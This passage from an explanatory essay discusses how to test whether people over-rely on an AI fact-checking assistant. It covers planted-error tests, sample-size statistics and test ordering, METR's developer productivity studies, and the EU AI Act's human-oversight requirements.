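The assessor also knows how they scored, unaided, on 100 claims before they first used the assistant. Two weeks after their last practice with the assistant, he tests them on 100 new claims without AI. Finally, he gives them a reasons test with 40 more claims, for which the assistant always answers "supported". In 20 of these, the trial behind the claim has a flaw that makes the verdict wrong, and in the other 20 he has repaired the flaw.

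| | Unaided score before | Unaided score after | Verdicts rejected, flaw present | Verdicts rejected, flaw repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 66% | 80% | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Trainee | 68% | 69% | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Carla | 70% | 55% | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Tom | 80% | 80% | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Ana mostly judges for herself and uses the advice well. She had reached 70 of her 87 matching answers before she saw any verdicts. She then accepted all 16 useful corrections and only 1 of 14 harmful ones, and she rarely objected when the flaw was gone. Her unaided score rose by 14 points, but the assessor can't credit the assistant with the gain, because Ana might have improved as much by practising without it.

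The trainee does better with the assistant than alone, since it changed 18 of her answers from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. But her unaided score barely changed, and she rejected almost as many of the assistant's flawless verdicts as its flawed ones. The assessor therefore can't conclude that she has learned from the assistant or would catch its mistakes.

Carla follows the assistant without telling its good advice from its bad. She took 69% of the useful corrections and 75% of the harmful ones, and she would have scored 80% by accepting everything. She also did worse alone than she used to, so she seems to have become dependent on the assistant. These tests don't show whether she defers to the assistant or conforms to what her supervisor expects. The assessor would have to compare the answers she gives in private with those she gives while observed.

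Tom's final answers look exactly like the trainee's in the first table, yet the advice changed none of them. He and the assistant made 13 of the same mistakes, when we would expect about 4 if their errors were unrelated. When he objects, he usually has a sound reason. He needs to practise on the kinds of claims that he and the assistant both get wrong. Warning him not to trust AI would be pointless. The service also shouldn't rely on him alone to check this assistant.

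### How much twenty errors can show

Ana rejected 13 of the 20 wrong verdicts, or 65%. If we treat the claims as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for her true rate is about 43% to 82%. The trainee rejected 7, with an interval of about 18% to 57%. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the two rates differ, but the interval for the difference, about −1 to 54 percentage points, includes zero. Twenty wrong verdicts are therefore too few to distinguish Ana firmly from the trainee, though they are enough to distinguish her from Carla, who rejected only 3. The interval for that difference is about 20 to 70 points.

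Ana's overall accuracy is clearly higher than the trainee's (93% against 81%). But half of that gap comes from claims where the assistant was right, so the gap doesn't show that Ana is better at catching the assistant's errors.

If the true rates were 65% and 35%, the assessor would need about 40 errors per person for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, that means 200 claims per person. To estimate one person's rate to within 10 points, he would need about 100 errors and so 500 claims, which would take almost 17 hours at two minutes each. He could save time by making the assistant wrong more often, but people might then treat it differently.

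Changes over time are just as uncertain. Even with 100 claims in each test, the interval is about 2 to 26 points for Ana's gain of 14 and about 2 to 28 for Carla's loss of 15. The trainee's gain of one point has an interval that runs from a loss of 12 to a gain of 14. These intervals assume that both sets of claims were equally hard. One person can take the sets in only one order, so to check this the assessor would have to try both sets on other people beforehand.

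### Why groups are easier to judge than individuals

Chance errors partly cancel out when the assessor averages over many people. Suppose each person in two groups of 50 faces 20 wrong verdicts, and people's true rates of rejecting them vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The assessor can then estimate the difference between the groups to within about 7 points either way, compared with about 20 for one person's rate. This works only if the assessor uses many different claims. Trattner warns that extra ratings can't fully make up for having too few items, because everyone may misjudge the same odd claim.

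The assessor can also estimate the average effect of practising with the AI by randomly assigning people to practise with or without it. But nobody knows how Carla would have scored if she had spent those months working by hand, and comparing her with a colleague who did so would mix the effect of practice with every other difference between them.

Ranking people makes the problem worse. If 30 trainees all had a true rate of 50%, the luckiest would typically reject about 14 of 20 wrong verdicts and the unluckiest about 6. Chance alone would produce that gap, which is bigger than the one between Ana and the trainee. A manager can reasonably use one person's result to decide what that person should practise next, but shouldn't dismiss or promote them because of it.

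### An order in which the tests don't spoil one another

Each test can change how people do on the next one. An order that limits this is:

1. *Unaided baseline.* People judge claims alone before they practise with the AI, because nobody can measure their starting point afterwards.
2. *Blind first answers.* After the practice period, they answer every claim in the two-stage test and write down their reasons before they see any advice. If the assessor showed them each verdict straight after each answer, early advice could influence their later first answers.
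3. *Mixed advice.* They see the AI's right and wrong verdicts on those claims and answer again, without learning which verdicts were wrong.
4. *Delayed new tasks.* They judge new claims without AI, after a break of a week or more.
5. *Reasons test.* This comes late because repairing flaws and asking people to find errors can teach them what to look for.
6. *Debrief.* The assessor explains the planted errors and gives the right answers.

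Each test needs its own set of claims, except that the second and third steps share one. Trattner recommends rotating the sets between people. Even with fresh claims, people can carry over a strategy from an earlier test. If someone needs a correction sooner, perhaps because she might act on a false health claim, the assessor should give it at once and record that he did. Trattner says researchers should not delay a necessary correction just to avoid affecting the results.

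The assessor can find shared errors without an extra session by comparing the first answers from step 2 with the AI's. Once he has those first answers, he can also test the AI for sycophancy without the participants.

### Shorter versions

A teacher could give her class ten questions without AI before a topic and ten new ones, in the classroom, a week or two after it. If a random half of the class practises with AI and the halves swap for the next topic, she can compare the two halves while giving every student the same opportunities. She should draw conclusions only about the class, because ten questions are too few to judge one student. A student who gets seven right has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89%.

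Employers often have more data but fewer known right answers to check it against. People Managing People's *Can You Measure Judgment?*, an article for human-resources managers, recommends tracking how often staff accept, modify or reject AI output, and treats modification as evidence that someone read it and thought about it. But people like to make small changes just to have a say, so an employer still needs reference answers for at least a sample of the work. The article also recommends planting errors in real tasks, though using past cases would be safer. It warns that staff will see planted errors as entrapment unless they know about the practice and managers use the results to help them improve.

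New staff have no earlier score for comparison, so an employer can compare them with colleagues who trained without AI, or have them work without AI first. According to People Managing People, the energy company Shell now has junior staff frame a problem and produce a first analysis before they use AI. If managers kept those analyses, they would have a record of what staff concluded before using AI, with little extra work.

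Someone testing themselves could collect 40 questions that have reliable answers, without looking at those answers, and write down their own answer and reason for each before asking the AI. A friend can plant a few errors in the AI's answers, since the person would recognize any they planted themselves. Afterwards, the person can count how many of their answers the AI improved and how many it made worse. A month later, they can try new questions without AI and compare their score with that of their first answers.

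### Why asking people is not enough

People can be very wrong about whether an AI system has helped them, so asking them is unreliable, though much quicker than testing. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In it, 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers decided at random whether the programmers could use AI for each task. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had actually taken them 19% longer when they could use it.

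The programmers also logged how long each task took, and the researchers calculated the slowdown from those logs. So the programmers could report their times well enough to reveal the slowdown, but they could not estimate it themselves. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each programmer had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. A trainee faces the same difficulty if her supervisor asks whether she would have reached a verdict without the assistant.

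In a February update, METR (2026) said that AI probably now speeds programmers up rather than slowing them down, but it called its new data unreliable because many programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The data come from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten programmers from the first study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new programmers (from 15% less to 9% more).

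The same thing could happen in a test for dependence. If the people who rely most on an assistant refuse to work without it, the assessor will test only those who rely on it least, and may conclude that the assistant does no harm. One programmer in METR's second experiment completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

Self-reports are still useful. METR learned by asking programmers that 30% to 50% of them were holding back tasks. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier study. Their caution might have made their estimates more accurate or just lower, and the survey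 can't show which. An assessor can ask trainees whether they felt watched or why they skipped a claim, but should test their independence rather than rely on their own opinion of it.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers over-reliance as part of human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware that they may trust the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and override it. The article doesn't set a maximum rate of over-reliance or require a particular test.

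These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

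Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a provider must do more than put a warning on the screen, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that organisations using a system share the duty, since they control things like workload and training. They note that a single decision will rarely prove over-reliance, and suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", though regulators are unlikely to demand anything so costly. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight, has a clause on automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance, and was open for comment until 7 October 2026.

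Testing overseers with a mix of right and wrong advice would provide the most direct evidence that they don't over-rely on a system. The test should count the right outputs they reject as well as the wrong ones they accept, because a warning can make people distrust everything. An assessor could find out whether the warning helps by showing it to a random half of the overseers. Asking overseers to predict where the system will fail would test whether they understand its limits, and comparing the answers they give in private with those they give when observed would test whether they feel free to override it.

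Article 14 doesn't mention what a delayed unassisted test measures, but the test could still help an organisation show that its overseers have the competence Article 26 requires. Because the Act sets no pass mark, good results on any of these tests would be evidence of compliance but wouldn't prove it.

Some oversight decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider counts a selection as fair if the rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, it misses that target, but an overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's number. In such a case, an assessor can't count the overseer's agreement with the system as an error, but can still plant factual mistakes, such as a missing qualification, to see whether the overseer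 notices them.
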